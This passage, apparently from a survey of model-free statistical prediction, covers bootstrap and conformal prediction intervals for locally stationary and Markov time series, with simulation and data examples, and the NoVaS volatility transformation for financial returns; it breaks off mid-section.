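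Das and Politis choose the window in two stages. They try a range of windows and keep those whose values $\hat D_t(Y_t)$ are closest to uniform by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, then choose the one with the smallest one-step forecast errors over the past record. They skip the first stage when the record has only about a hundred values. A window that gives good point forecasts may still give intervals with the wrong coverage, so they recommend choosing a second window for the re-estimation step of the bootstrap. They run a bootstrap inside the bootstrap and pick the window whose intervals cover artificial next values at the intended rate.

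### Simulated series with a trend

Das and Politis compared the methods on two kinds of series with 1,000 values. Both kinds added stationary noise to a sine-wave trend, so the additive model was true for both. The noise followed a fifth-order autoregression in one kind and a threshold autoregression in the other, which switches between two linear equations depending on whether the last value was above 0.6. The model-based competitor estimated the trend and scale and fitted an autoregression to what remained.

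The next table shows mean squared errors from 500 series, and the coverage and average length of nominal 90% intervals from 250 series. All the methods in the table leave out the current value when estimating that value's distribution or trend.

| Method | Autoregressive noise: error | Coverage (length) | Threshold noise: error | Coverage (length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, local constant | 0.0288 | 88% (0.70) | 0.842 | 86% (3.27) |
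| Model-based, local linear | 0.0285 | 92% (0.78) | 0.800 | 85% (3.12) |
| Model-free, local constant | 0.0296 | 85% (0.74) | 0.862 | 88% (4.00) |
| Model-free, monotone | 0.0283 | 89% (0.73) | 0.821 | 89% (3.89) |
| Model-free, monotone, autoregressive covariances | 0.0283 | 88% (0.74) | 0.786 | 86% (3.79) |

With autoregressive noise, the local linear model-based method and the monotone model-free methods performed about equally well. The model-based intervals had slightly higher coverage but were longer, and each coverage figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The model-based method beat the model-free versions without the monotone correction, so how the forecaster handled the boundary mattered more here than whether the method used a model.

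With threshold noise, the model-free intervals in the table came closer to 90% coverage partly because they were longer. The model-free advantage was clearer when the estimates included the current value. The monotone version then had 86% coverage with an average length of 2.66, compared with 81% and 2.78 for the local linear model-based method.

All the point forecasts in the threshold case were poor. The noise added at each step has variance 0.16, so a forecaster who knew the trend and the equations would have a mean squared error of 0.16, about a fifth of the lowest error in the table. The model-based method forecasts with a linear equation, and the model-free method is linear on the normal scale, so neither can represent the switch. An estimate of the next value's distribution given recent values could capture the switch. *Optimal Transport Guarantees to Nonparametric Regression for Locally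 Stationary Time Series* proves that kernel estimates of such conditional distributions converge for locally stationary series.

### Monsoon records from a stalagmite

The climate application uses a stalagmite from southern Oman that grew over about 10,300 years. Researchers drilled 1,345 samples along it and measured the ratio of two oxygen isotopes in each. Low values indicate a strong monsoon. Das and Politis took the last 270 measurements, treated them as evenly spaced, and forecast the final 62 one at a time. That final stretch has a roughly linear trend.

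They also compared their point forecasts with RAMPFIT, an algorithm that Manfred Mudelsee designed for climate transitions. It fits a level stretch, a sloping ramp and another level stretch, and does not produce prediction intervals. The table again shows the versions that leave out the current value:

| Method | Mean squared error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, local linear | 0.042 | 87% | 0.87 |
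| Model-free, local constant | 0.040 | 94% | 0.80 |
| Model-free, monotone | 0.035 | 90% | 0.72 |
| Model-free, monotone, autoregressive covariances | 0.036 | 89% | 0.74 |
| RAMPFIT | 0.039 | – | – |

The monotone method had shorter intervals and better coverage than the local linear model-based method. Das and Politis suggest that the additive model does not fit these data. With only 62 forecasts, the standard error of each coverage figure is about 4 points, so the coverage results alone are not conclusive.

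A model-free variant had the lowest error, 0.034, but it was the best of 24 tested on the same 62 values, which exaggerates its advantage. More convincing evidence is that all eight variants with the monotone correction had smaller errors than RAMPFIT and all four model-based variants, while only six of the other sixteen model-free variants beat RAMPFIT. For the next, unobserved measurement, RAMPFIT and the best model-free variant both forecast about −0.81, and the monotone method gave a 90% interval from −1.165 to −0.513.

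### Images and other random fields

A random field is a set of values indexed by position instead of time, such as the pixels of an image. Pixels have no natural order, so Das, Zhang and Politis (2022) ordered them row by row and forecast each pixel from those before it, in *Model-Based and Model-Free point prediction algorithms for locally stationary random fields*. The transformation is otherwise the same, with a local plane instead of a local line. They tested only point forecasts.

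On 100 simulated fields with an additive trend and autoregressive noise, the local linear model-based method had the lowest mean squared error, 0.0139, against 0.0141 for the monotone model-free method. Das and colleagues also forecast one pixel near the centre of each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs. The model-free method with Hansen's correction had the lowest error there, 0.160, against 0.164 with the monotone correction and 0.179 for the best model-based method. They attribute the model-free methods' advantage to the additive model being wrong for photographs. Hansen's correction probably did slightly better than the monotone correction because the images had no strong trend at that pixel to extrapolate.

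## Markov series and estimated conditional distributions

The normal-score methods are linear on the normal scale, so they cannot represent a series that becomes more volatile after a large value or that switches between two rules. A forecaster can handle both cases by directly estimating the distribution of the next value given the most recent values. A single observed series can be enough for this if it is Markov of low order. Pan and Politis (2014), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for Markov processes*, assume only that the series is Markov of some order $p$; it need not follow an autoregressive equation.

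### One unknown function

Write $X_{t-1} = (Y_{t-1},\dots,Y_{t-p})$ for the last $p$ values before time $t$, and let

$$F(y \mid x) = P(Y_t \le y \mid X_{t-1} = x).$$

In a strictly stationary Markov series this function is the same at every time, so the Rosenblatt transformation becomes

$$V_t = F(Y_t \mid X_{t-1}), \qquad t = p+1,\dots,n.$$

The first $p$ values have shorter histories, so each needs its own distribution function. With $p=2$, for example, $V_1$ requires the distribution of a single value and $V_2$ the distribution of a value given one earlier value. Dai and colleagues drop these first few noise values because their estimates may be inaccurate. Politis (2015) explains in *Model free inference in statistics how and why* that when $p=1$, the forecaster can estimate everything from the $n-1$ pairs of successive observations.

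Gilda's series with the louder noise, $Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + \sigma_t\varepsilon_t$ with $\sigma_t^2 = 0.2 + 0.4\,Y_{t-1}^2$, is Markov of order 1. Suppose it once moved from 0 to 0.38. After a zero, the next value has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.45, so 0.38 was at the 80th percentile and $V_t = 0.80$. If the latest value is 1.5, the next one has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 1.05, so the old observation contributes the 80th percentile of that distribution, 1.63, as a candidate. Resampling ordinary residuals would ignore the higher volatility after 1.5 and add 0.38 to 0.75, giving 1.13.

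### The kernel estimator

The forecaster does not know $F$ and estimates it from what followed similar stretches of the past:

$$\hat F(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=p+1}^{n} W_h(X_{i-1}, x)\,K\big((y-Y_i)/h_0\big)}{\sum_{i=p+1}^{n} W_h(X_{i-1}, x)}.$$

The weight $W_h$ is a product of $p$ bell-shaped kernels, one for each lag, so a past stretch gets a large weight only if it is close to $x$ at every lag. $K$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and replaces the jump that each observation would otherwise add to the distribution function. The bandwidths $h$ and $h_0$ control smoothing across histories and across next values, respectively.

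Suppose $p=1$, the latest value is 2, and the record contains only four pairs. With normal curves and $h = 0.5$, the weights are:

| Past value | Value that followed | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 2.1 | 2.4 | 41% |
| 2.6 | 1.9 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

Without smoothing across next values, the estimated probability that the next value is at most 2 is 59%, which is the total weight on 1.5, 1.9 and 0.2. Smoothing with $h_0 = 0.2$ lowers it to 54%, because 1.9 is so close to 2 that only part of its weight counts.

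The best rate for $h$ is still $n^{-1/(4+p)}$, while $h_0$ should shrink faster, in proportion to $n^{-2/(4+p)}$. With one lag and 1,000 observations, these factors are 0.25 and 0.063. The next values need less smoothing because the estimate already averages over many of them. The rates don't determine the constants, so Dai and colleagues choose both bandwidths by cross-validation, which leaves out observations in turn and finds the bandwidths that best predict them.

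### The forecast and the bootstrap

The point forecast averages the candidates from all the recovered noise values:

$$\hat Y_{n+1} = \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{t=p+1}^{n}\hat F^{-1}(V_t \mid X_n).$$

If the recovered values are close to uniform, the point forecast is close to the mean of $\hat F(\cdot \mid X_n)$. With a symmetric smoothing curve, that mean is the weighted average of the values that followed similar histories, which is 1.94 in the example. A forecaster could get nearly the same point forecast from an ordinary local average, so the transformation is useful mainly for the prediction interval.

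For the interval, the forecaster uses the forward bootstrap, with noise values $V^*_t$ drawn from the recovered ones. Each artificial value is

$$Y^*_t = \hat F^{-1}(V^*_t \mid X^*_{t-1}).$$

The forecaster discards a long initial stretch so that the starting values no longer matter, and re-estimates $F$ from the rest. A variant computes the $V_t$ with leave-one-out estimates.

Pan and Politis compare this model-free bootstrap with two older methods. The local bootstrap draws the next artificial value from the recorded values that followed similar ones, so it can only produce values already in the record. After a 2, for example, it would draw 1.5 with probability 38% and 2.4 with probability 41%. The other method draws from an estimated transition density, the density of the next value given the last $p$ values. It is equivalent to the limit version of the model-free bootstrap if both use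 the same estimate of $F$, because applying $\hat F^{-1}$ to fresh uniform noise produces draws from that density.

Horowitz (2003), in *Bootstrap Methods for Markov Processes*, had already proposed a bootstrap for series that are Markov or approximately Markov. He wanted an alternative to the block bootstrap, whose errors shrink only slightly faster than those of standard large-sample approximations.

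Pan and Politis also tried each method in a forward and a backward form. The backward form starts from the latest observed values and generates the artificial series backwards in time, so the series ends with those values.

*Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* gives the rates for the two bandwidth remedies against smoothing bias in nonparametric autoregressions of order 1. The first is to let the bandwidth $h$ shrink faster than $n^{-1/5}$. The second is to keep $h$ at the rate $n^{-1/5}$ and generate the artificial series with a wider bandwidth $g$, with $g/h$ growing without limit.

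### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids artificial series. The forecaster adds each candidate for the next value to the data in turn, as if it had occurred, scores every observation by how unusual it looks, and keeps the candidate unless its score is among the highest. With 99 observations and a coverage target of 90%, there are 100 scores including the candidate's, and the forecaster rejects the candidate if its score is one of the ten highest. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, and no scores are tied, the true next value is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the forecaster keeps it with probability exactly 90%. Under the same conditions, with $n$ observations and a target of $1-\alpha$, the coverage is between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The lower limit holds even if the scores come from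 a very poor forecasting method, although the set of kept values may then be too wide to be useful.

### Conformal prediction for Markov series

Markov data are not exchangeable, but the true noise values $V_t$ are, because they are i.i.d. In *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Dai and colleagues therefore apply the conformal method to the transformed values. They call the result Markov distributional conformal prediction (MDCP). For each candidate $y$ it works as follows:

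1. Add the pair $(X_n, y)$ to the data and re-estimate $F$.
2. Use the new estimate to compute the percentile $U_t$ of every past value given its own history, and the percentile $U_{n+1}$ of the candidate given $X_n$.
3. Score each percentile by its distance from the middle, $|U_t - 1/2|$.
4. Keep $y$ if more than a share $\alpha$ of the scores, including its own, are at least as large as its own.

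The interval runs from the smallest candidate kept to the largest. The candidates form a fine grid between $-\max|Y_t|$ and $\max|Y_t|$, so the interval cannot extend beyond the largest absolute value seen so far.

Scoring by percentile lets the width of the interval follow the volatility of the series. If the forecaster fitted an ordinary autoregression to Gilda's series and scored each value by the size of its residual, the interval would have the same width every day, and its coverage would still be far too low after large values.

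PMDCP, a leave-one-out version, estimates each observation's percentile without using that observation, then uses these percentiles to choose the endpoints of the prediction interval. For example, if 5% of the past percentiles lie outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99, a 95% interval runs from about the 1st to the 99th percentile of the estimated distribution, instead of from the 2.5th to the 97.5th.

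#### Why some MDCP intervals are very wide

In plain MDCP, the candidate influences the estimate of its own percentile and pulls it towards the middle. If the candidate has a share $w$ of the weight at $X_n$, its score cannot exceed $(1-w)/2$, however extreme it is. For a 95% interval, the forecaster rejects scores above about 0.475 if the past percentiles are close to uniform. A candidate with more than 5% of the weight cannot reach that threshold, so the method keeps every value on the grid. This happens when fewer than about 19 past histories resemble the latest one, which can occur even in a long record if the latest value is unusually high or low.

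A very wide interval is reasonable when the record contains almost no relevant information, but here its length depends on where the grid ends. PMDCP does not have this problem because the candidate has no weight in its own percentile.

### The coverage bound

Let $N = n-p+1$. Dai and colleagues prove that

$$\big|P(Y_{n+1} \in \text{interval}) - (1-\alpha)\big| \le 24\,C + 4e^{-8NC^2} + 2S_N,$$

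where $5C$ is of the order of

$$\frac{\log N}{\sqrt{N h^p}} + h^2.$$

This expression bounds the largest error of $\hat F$ over all histories and next values. The quantity $S_N$, which tends to zero, accounts for the chance that the error exceeds this bound.

The proof assumes a strictly stationary Markov series of known order $p$ whose dependence fades at least exponentially. $F$ must have two continuous derivatives in $x$, and the density of the next value must be positive whatever came before. The bandwidths must shrink slowly enough for the number of matches to keep growing. The data must be bounded, but the bound can be arbitrarily large, and this assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

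The exact guarantee for exchangeable data does not hold for a time series, because the forecaster has to estimate the percentiles. When the pairs $(X,Y)$ are exchangeable and the estimate treats them all alike, the scores are exchangeable too, and errors in the estimate cannot affect coverage. In a time series the pairs overlap. With $p=1$, $Y_5$ is the response in one pair and the predictor in the next, so swapping two pairs usually produces a list that no series could have generated. The scores are then approximately exchangeable only to the extent that the estimated percentiles are close to the true ones, so the bound includes the error of $\hat F$.

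The bound is also far too loose to use as a guarantee. Its constants are unknown, but if we set them to 1 and take $p=1$ and $h = N^{-1/5}$, the first term is 2.4 for 1,000 observations, while a coverage error cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 0.05 only at about 160 million observations. The theorem is useful because it shows that the error tends to zero and what the error depends on. The same uniform bound on the error of $\hat F$ makes the bootstrap intervals asymptotically valid, although Dai and colleagues note that no finite-sample bound exists for them.

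### Coverage on average and after the latest value

The bound concerns coverage on average over all records and all latest values, which can hide poor coverage after turbulent periods. The forecaster knows the latest value, so the more relevant probability is

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in \text{interval} \mid X_n).$$

Exact coverage of this kind is impossible without assumptions about $F$, but Dai and colleagues prove that MDCP's coverage tends to the target under their assumptions. Earlier conformal methods for dependent data often split the record into one part for estimation and another for scoring, to weaken the dependence between them. MDCP uses the whole record for both.

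Dai and colleagues prove the same result under a different condition on the dependence, which requires that today's value change little if fresh draws replace the noise from long ago. They illustrate the condition with autoregressions whose noise takes only two values. One example is $Y_t = \tfrac12 Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin. Every past toss can be read from the binary digits of $Y_t$, so the dependence never fades in the usual technical sense, but old tosses barely affect the size of $Y_t$. The example satisfies the new condition but not the theorem's other assumptions, because the series can move from any value to only two possible values, so the next value has no density.

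### Simulated coverage

Dai and colleagues tested the four methods on two Markov series of order 1. Model 1 is $Y_t = \sin(Y_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$, and model 2 is $Y_t = 0.8\log(1 + 3Y_{t-1}^2) + \varepsilon_t$.

The errors $\varepsilon_t$ had variance 1 and were either normal or Laplace, a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Each simulated record had 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 observations. There were 1,000 records for each combination and 250 bootstrap rounds for each interval.

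For every record, they drew 5,000 possible next values from the true equation, starting from the record's latest value, and counted how many fell inside the interval. This gives the coverage of each interval. The mean over 1,000 records gives the average coverage, and the standard deviation shows how much coverage varies with the record and its latest value.

The next table gives results for nominal 95% intervals in model 1 with normal errors, first with 50 observations and then with 1,000. A forecaster who knew the model would give an interval of length 3.92.

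| Method | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Average length | Standard deviation of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bootstrap | 90.9% → 93.4% | 6.5 → 3.0 | 3.74 → 3.79 | 0.65 → 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 95.5% → 94.7% | 4.8 → 5.2 | 4.99 → 4.70 | 0.88 → 0.31 |
| MDCP | 95.1% → 94.5% | 4.2 → 1.8 | 4.66 → 3.99 | 1.02 → 0.68 |
| PMDCP | 95.5% → 94.5% | 4.8 → 2.9 | 4.72 → 3.92 | 0.98 → 0.31 |

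In the four combinations of model and error distribution, the basic bootstrap covered between 88.0% and 90.9% with 50 observations and between 92.6% and 93.4% with 1,000. With 50 observations, the other three methods covered between 94.5% and 96.2% in all four combinations. The standard errors of the average coverages are about 0.2 points or less, too small to explain the basic bootstrap's shortfall. Its intervals are shorter than the ideal on average, even with 1,000 observations.

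At 95% coverage with 50 observations, the MDCP intervals were 19% longer than the ideal and the leave-one-out bootstrap intervals 27% longer. With 1,000 observations, both conformal methods came within 2% of the ideal length.

The leave-one-out bootstrap did not improve in the same way in model 1. Its intervals had an average length of 4.70, about what a forecaster would need without knowing the latest value, since the series has a long-run standard deviation of about 1.21. A correctly centred interval of that length would cover 98% of next values, so the average coverage of 94.7% means that many of the intervals were badly centred. Coverage also varied slightly more than with 50 observations. In model 2 with normal errors, the method's average interval length fell as expected, from 5.07 to 3.97.

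Model 2 with Laplace errors was harder for every method. The ideal length is 4.24:

| Method | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Average length | Standard deviation of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bootstrap | 88.1% → 92.6% | 9.2 → 3.5 | 3.68 → 3.96 | 1.06 → 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 96.0% → 94.7% | 4.4 → 3.3 | 5.99 → 4.58 | 2.02 → 0.86 |
| MDCP | 94.9% → 94.5% | 4.9 → 2.4 | 6.40 → 4.78 | 2.85 → 2.39 |
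| PMDCP | 94.9% → 94.6% | 7.0 → 4.5 | 5.75 → 4.50 | 1.83 → 0.77 |

With 1,000 observations, the lengths of the MDCP intervals still had a standard deviation of 2.39, three times that of the PMDCP intervals. Dai and colleagues found that a few MDCP intervals were extremely wide, as expected from the argument about the candidate's own weight.

They recommend the basic bootstrap when computing power is limited, the leave-one-out bootstrap for users who would rather cover too much than too little, and PMDCP for users who want a balance. They favor PMDCP partly because they find its coverage more concentrated around the target. For 95% intervals, however, its coverage had a lower standard deviation than the leave-one-out bootstrap's only in model 1 with normal errors and at least 250 observations, and a higher one than plain MDCP's in every setting. PMDCP's advantage over MDCP is that its interval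 lengths are more stable.

Both models add noise of constant size to a function of the previous value. A nonparametric autoregression with resampled residuals would be valid for these series, so the simulations do not test the main reason for estimating the whole conditional distribution, and a series like Gilda's would be a better test.

### Weekly stock returns

The real data are the weekly log returns of the S&P 500 stock index from 1988 to 1997, 521 observations in all. Dai and colleagues predicted each week from the preceding 100 weeks, and then repeated the exercise with the preceding 250. This gave 421 and 271 forecasts. The table shows the results for nominal 95% intervals, with lengths in percentage points of return:

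| Method | 100 weeks: coverage | Length | 250 weeks: coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bootstrap | 88.8% | 5.8 | 91.9% | 5.6 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 93.8% | 6.8 | 93.0% | 6.2 |
| MDCP | 93.4% | 6.5 | 93.0% | 6.2 |
| PMDCP | 93.4% | 6.5 | 93.7% | 6.1 |

With 100 weeks, the basic bootstrap covered 374 of the 421 returns, about 26 fewer than it should have. The other methods covered 393 to 395, so their ranking depends on two forecasts. With 250 weeks, the best and worst methods differed by five forecasts out of 271. The MDCP intervals again varied most in length with this longer window, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points against 1.0 for PMDCP.

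The test confirms that the basic bootstrap's prediction intervals contain the outcome too rarely in short records. It cannot measure coverage after a particular return, because each week has only one outcome. It also doesn't show that using the latest return improves prediction, since the comparison includes neither a GARCH model nor the plain range of past returns.

### Choosing the order

The theorems assume that $p$ is known. For the S&P 500 returns, Dai and colleagues use $p=1$, based on a test for the Markov property that Chen and Hong published in 2012. Such a test can reject an order, but a series that passes may still depend on older values in a way the test doesn't detect. No rule can establish from data alone that a series has a finite order.

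If $p$ is too small, the flaw in the prediction intervals is easy to miss. Suppose $Y_t = 0.8\,Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$ with standard normal noise, and the forecaster assumes order 1. The latest value doesn't help predict the next one, so with plenty of data the 95% interval is always ±3.27, the range that contains 95% of the series in the long run. It covers the next value 95% of the time, both on average and given any latest value. But if the value before the latest was 3, the next value has mean 2.4, and the interval covers it only 81% of the time. The correct interval, from 0.44 to 4.36, is much shorter.

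This mistake shows up in the recovered noise. Each $V_t$ is uniform and independent of $Y_{t-1}$, but $V_t$ and $V_{t-2}$ are strongly correlated. A forecaster can therefore start with $p=1$ and add lags until the recovered values no longer depend on older observations, then check whether the longer history improves forecasts on later data.

If $p$ is too large, the method is still valid in the limit but needs many more observations. With 1,000 observations, going from one lag to three raises the order of the estimation error from 0.063 to 0.14, again ignoring constants. Giving each lag its own bandwidth can help, because cross-validation tends to choose a very wide bandwidth for an irrelevant lag. This weights all the lag's past values almost equally and effectively removes it.

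A forecaster who needs several lags can restrict the form of the dependence. An additive autoregression, $Y_t = f_1(Y_{t-1}) + f_2(Y_{t-2}) + \varepsilon_t$, requires estimating only functions of one variable. Carnegie Mellon University's *Model-Agnostic Prediction*, a lecture on nonlinear forecasting, fits such a model to lynx data. But the additive model again assumes that the noise has the same distribution whatever the past values. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of the Model-free Bootstrap*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, instead adapts Pan and Politis's Markov method to quantile autoregressions. In the standard linear form, each quantile of the next value is a linear function of the last $p$ values, with its own coefficients. With five lags, each quantile requires six coefficients instead of a function of five variables, and the spread and shape of the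 distribution can still change with the past.

Neither restriction suits volatility that depends on a long history. In a GARCH model with a coefficient of 0.9 on the previous day's variance, the squared return from ten days ago still has 39% of the weight of yesterday's. Such returns are not Markov of any finite order. If weekly S&P 500 returns behave similarly, order 1 is only an approximation, and a kernel estimate with ten lags would need far more than 521 observations.

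## The NoVaS transformation for financial returns

*A normalizing and variance-stabilizing transformation for financial time series* (Politis, 2003) introduced NoVaS as a modification of the ARCH model. NoVaS combines many past returns into one measure of recent volatility, with weights that depend on only one or two numbers. It can therefore allow for volatility with a long memory without estimating a function of many lags.

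### Returns with changing volatility

If $P_t$ is the price of a share at the end of day $t$, the share's daily log return in per cent is $Y_t = 100\log(P_t/P_{t-1})$. A rise from 50 to 51 gives a return of 1.98. Daily returns average close to zero and have little autocorrelation, so their direction is hard to predict. Their size is more predictable because large moves tend to follow large moves. Volatility is the standard deviation of the next return given the past, although some papers use the word for the variance.

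Extreme returns are also much more common than under a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues report a kurtosis between 10 and 13 for the daily returns of the German, Swiss and Austrian stock indices from 2006 to 2023, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

Changing volatility can produce such heavy tails by itself. In the earlier market example, returns are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5% on calm days and 2% on turbulent days, which make up a fifth of all days. Together, the returns have a kurtosis of 9.75. Dividing each return by that day's standard deviation would give standard normal noise, but the forecaster has to estimate the standard deviation from the returns.

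Robert Engle's 1982 model of autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity (ARCH) makes the variance depend on the last $p$ squared returns:

$$Y_t = Z_t\sqrt{a + a_1 Y_{t-1}^2 + \cdots + a_p Y_{t-p}^2}.$$

The $Z_t$ are i.i.d. and, in Engle's version, standard normal. A long memory requires many coefficients, so in 1986 Tim Bollerslev proposed the generalized form, GARCH. Its most popular version, GARCH(1,1), has only three:

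$$Y_t = h_t Z_t, \qquad h_t^2 = C + A\,Y_{t-1}^2 + B\,h_{t-1}^2.$$

Let $A = 0.1$, $B = 0.85$ and $C = 0.05$, which gives a long-run variance of 1. If today's variance is 1 and today's return is 4%, tomorrow's variance is $0.05 + 1.6 + 0.85 = 2.5$. The expected excess over 1 then shrinks by 5% a day and halves in about 14 trading days.

Substituting the equation for $h_t^2$ into itself repeatedly shows that GARCH(1,1) is an ARCH model with infinitely many lags:

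$$h_t^2 = \frac{C}{1-B} + A\left(Y_{t-1}^2 + B\,Y_{t-2}^2 + B^2\,Y_{t-3}^2 + \cdots\right).$$

### Why the current return enters the denominator

Solving the ARCH equation for its noise gives a candidate for the transformation:

$$Z_t = \frac{Y_t}{\sqrt{a + a_1 Y_{t-1}^2 + \cdots + a_p Y_{t-p}^2}}.$$

If Engle's model were true, these values would be standard normal. Politis (2004) points out in *A heavy-tailed distribution for ARCH residuals with application to volatility prediction* that with real data their kurtosis is usually lower than that of the returns but still well above 3. Practitioners often respond by assuming that the noise follows a heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's $t$. Politis considers that choice arbitrary and changes the denominator instead.

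The ARCH denominator measures volatility from earlier returns only, so it lags when volatility jumps. Suppose the calm market has just become turbulent, and the standard deviation estimated from past returns is still 0.5%. A return of 2%, which is ordinary for a turbulent day, then gives a noise value of 2/0.5 = 4. Standard normal noise is that extreme only about once in 16,000 draws. If the current squared return receives 10% of the weight, the denominator rises to $\sqrt{0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 0.25} = 0.79$ and the noise value falls to 2.5.

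Politis sees no reason to exclude the current return from an estimate of current volatility, since the transformation still uses only present and past data. The NoVaS formula is

$$W_t = \frac{Y_t}{\sqrt{V_{t-1} + a_0 Y_t^2}}, \qquad V_{t-1} = \alpha s_{t-1}^2 + a_1 Y_{t-1}^2 + \cdots + a_p Y_{t-p}^2,$$

where $s_{t-1}^2$ is the variance of all returns before day $t$. The term $\alpha s_{t-1}^2$ replaces the constant $a$ in the ARCH model. That constant depends on whether the returns are in per cent or decimals, but $\alpha$ does not.

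None of the weights can be negative, and they must sum to one:

$$\alpha + a_0 + a_1 + \cdots + a_p = 1.$$

The expression under the root is then a weighted average of variance estimates, so on average it is close to the variance of the returns, and $W_t$ has a variance close to 1. To keep that variance steady over time as well, the average must give most of its weight to recent returns.

### Choosing the weights

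Chen and Politis (2020), in *Time-varying NoVaS Versus GARCH*, describe two basic schemes, both with $\alpha = 0$. Simple NoVaS gives the current square and the $p$ previous ones equal weights of $1/(p+1)$. Exponential NoVaS uses weights that decline with age:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{-ci}}{\sum_{j=0}^{p} e^{-cj}}, \qquad i = 0,1,\dots,p.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and a large $p$, the current square has a weight of 0.095, and the weights halve about every seven days.

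The forecaster chooses $c$ to bring the kurtosis of the $W_t$ as close to 3 as possible. If $c$ is very small, the denominator averages over a long period and hardly changes, so the kurtosis is usually well above 3. If $c$ is very large, almost all the weight is on the current square, so $W_t$ is close to 1 or −1 and its kurtosis is close to 1. (Chen and Politis write that $W_t$ would then resemble the original returns, but this overlooks the current square in the denominator.) Since the kurtosis changes continuously with $c$, it equals 3 for some value in between. Politis notes that without the current square, generally no choice of weights gives a kurtosis of 3.

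Chen and Politis start with $p$ equal to about a quarter of the sample size and search for $c$ on a coarse grid, then on a finer one. They drop weights below 0.01 and rescale the rest to sum to one. With $c = 0.1$, this leaves weights on the current return and the 22 before it.

The generalized versions of both schemes give the long-run variance a positive weight $\alpha$ and divide the remaining $1-\alpha$ among the squared returns. The forecaster uses the kurtosis rule to choose $p$ or $c$ for each $\alpha$ on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, …, 0.7, and then keeps the $\alpha$ that performs best at the intended task, such as predicting volatility.

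If the market changes over the years, the forecaster can fit the weights to a moving window. Chen and Politis use windows of about 125 or 250 trading days. They expect NoVaS to need a shorter window than GARCH because it avoids maximum likelihood estimation, which is often unreliable for GARCH models with fewer than about 300 observations.

### What matching the kurtosis leaves unchecked

Returns are roughly symmetric, so they differ from a normal distribution mainly in their heavy tails. Kurtosis measures this difference with a single number that is easy to interpret. Chen and Politis report that other measures of normality, such as the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, give similar results in practice.

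However, a distribution with a kurtosis of 3 is not necessarily normal. A variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each has mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis 3. A distribution with a kurtosis of 3 can also be skewed. A variable with two possible values, the larger of which occurs 21% of the time, has a kurtosis of 3 and a skewness of 1.41. *NoVaS Transformations* extends the method to clearly asymmetric returns and offers the uniform distribution as an alternative target.

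Dependence is a more serious problem for forecasting. The construction controls only the variance and kurtosis of the $W_t$, although Chen and Politis call them "i.i.d. by construction, not by assumption". For independence, they rely on the finding that the $W_t$ are uncorrelated in many real series, but lack of correlation implies independence only if the values are jointly normal. Wu and colleagues write that matching the distribution of single values "seems sufficient" for joint normality in practice, which is an empirical judgement.

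A lack of autocorrelation in the $W_t$ is also weak evidence that the weights are good. NoVaS keeps the sign of each return, so if the signs are random, the $W_t$ are uncorrelated whatever the weights are. The autocorrelations of $W_t^2$ are a better check. In exponential NoVaS, the kurtosis rule already determines the only free parameter, so a forecaster who finds correlation in the squares has to switch to a version with more parameters.

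### Turning noise back into returns

The forecaster knows $V_{t-1}$ before day $t$. Squaring the NoVaS formula gives

$$W_t^2\left(V_{t-1} + a_0 Y_t^2\right) = Y_t^2.$$

Collecting the terms in $Y_t^2$ and taking the root with the same sign as $W_t$ gives the inverse:

$$Y_t = U_t\sqrt{V_{t-1}}, \qquad U_t = \frac{W_t}{\sqrt{1 - a_0 W_t^2}}.$$

Some papers, including *A New Model-free Prediction Method*, write the inverse as a positive square root. This gives the size of the return but not its sign, which is not needed to forecast squared returns.

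Suppose the current square has a weight of 0.2 and the previous one 0.3, and the remaining 0.5 is on a long-run variance of 1. If the previous return was 2, then $V_{t-1} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 4 = 1.7$. The inverse gives these returns:

| Noise $W_t$ | $1 - 0.2\,W_t^2$ | Return $Y_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5.83 |
| 2.2 | 0.032 | 16.0 |

Doubling the noise from 1 to 2 quadruples the return, and increasing it another 10%, to 2.2, nearly triples the return again. The return grows without limit as the noise approaches $1/\sqrt{0.2} \approx 2.24$.

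No noise value can exceed that limit. The denominator of the NoVaS formula is at least $\sqrt{a_0 Y_t^2}$, so

$$|W_t| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_0}}.$$

The noise can therefore only be approximately normal. In the example, a standard normal variable would fall beyond the limit 2.5% of the time. Chen and Politis suggest keeping $a_0$ at or below 1/9, which raises the limit to at least 3 and lowers that share to 0.3% or less. If the kurtosis rule selects a larger $a_0$, the forecaster reduces $c$ until $a_0$ is small enough, and the kurtosis may then no longer equal 3.

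The limit model-free bootstrap draws noise from a standard normal distribution truncated at $\pm 1/\sqrt{a_0}$, while the model-free bootstrap resamples the recovered $W_t$. When a resampled $W_i$ is substituted into the inverse, $Y_i^2$ cancels and leaves $U_i = Y_i/\sqrt{V_{i-1}}$, which is the old return divided by a volatility estimate that excludes it. The same cancellation produced leave-one-out residuals in Politis's regression method. With resampled noise, $a_0$ therefore affects the forecast only through the other weights that the kurtosis rule selects.

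### Forecasting squared returns

Squared returns are the usual target in volatility forecasting. The predictive equation is

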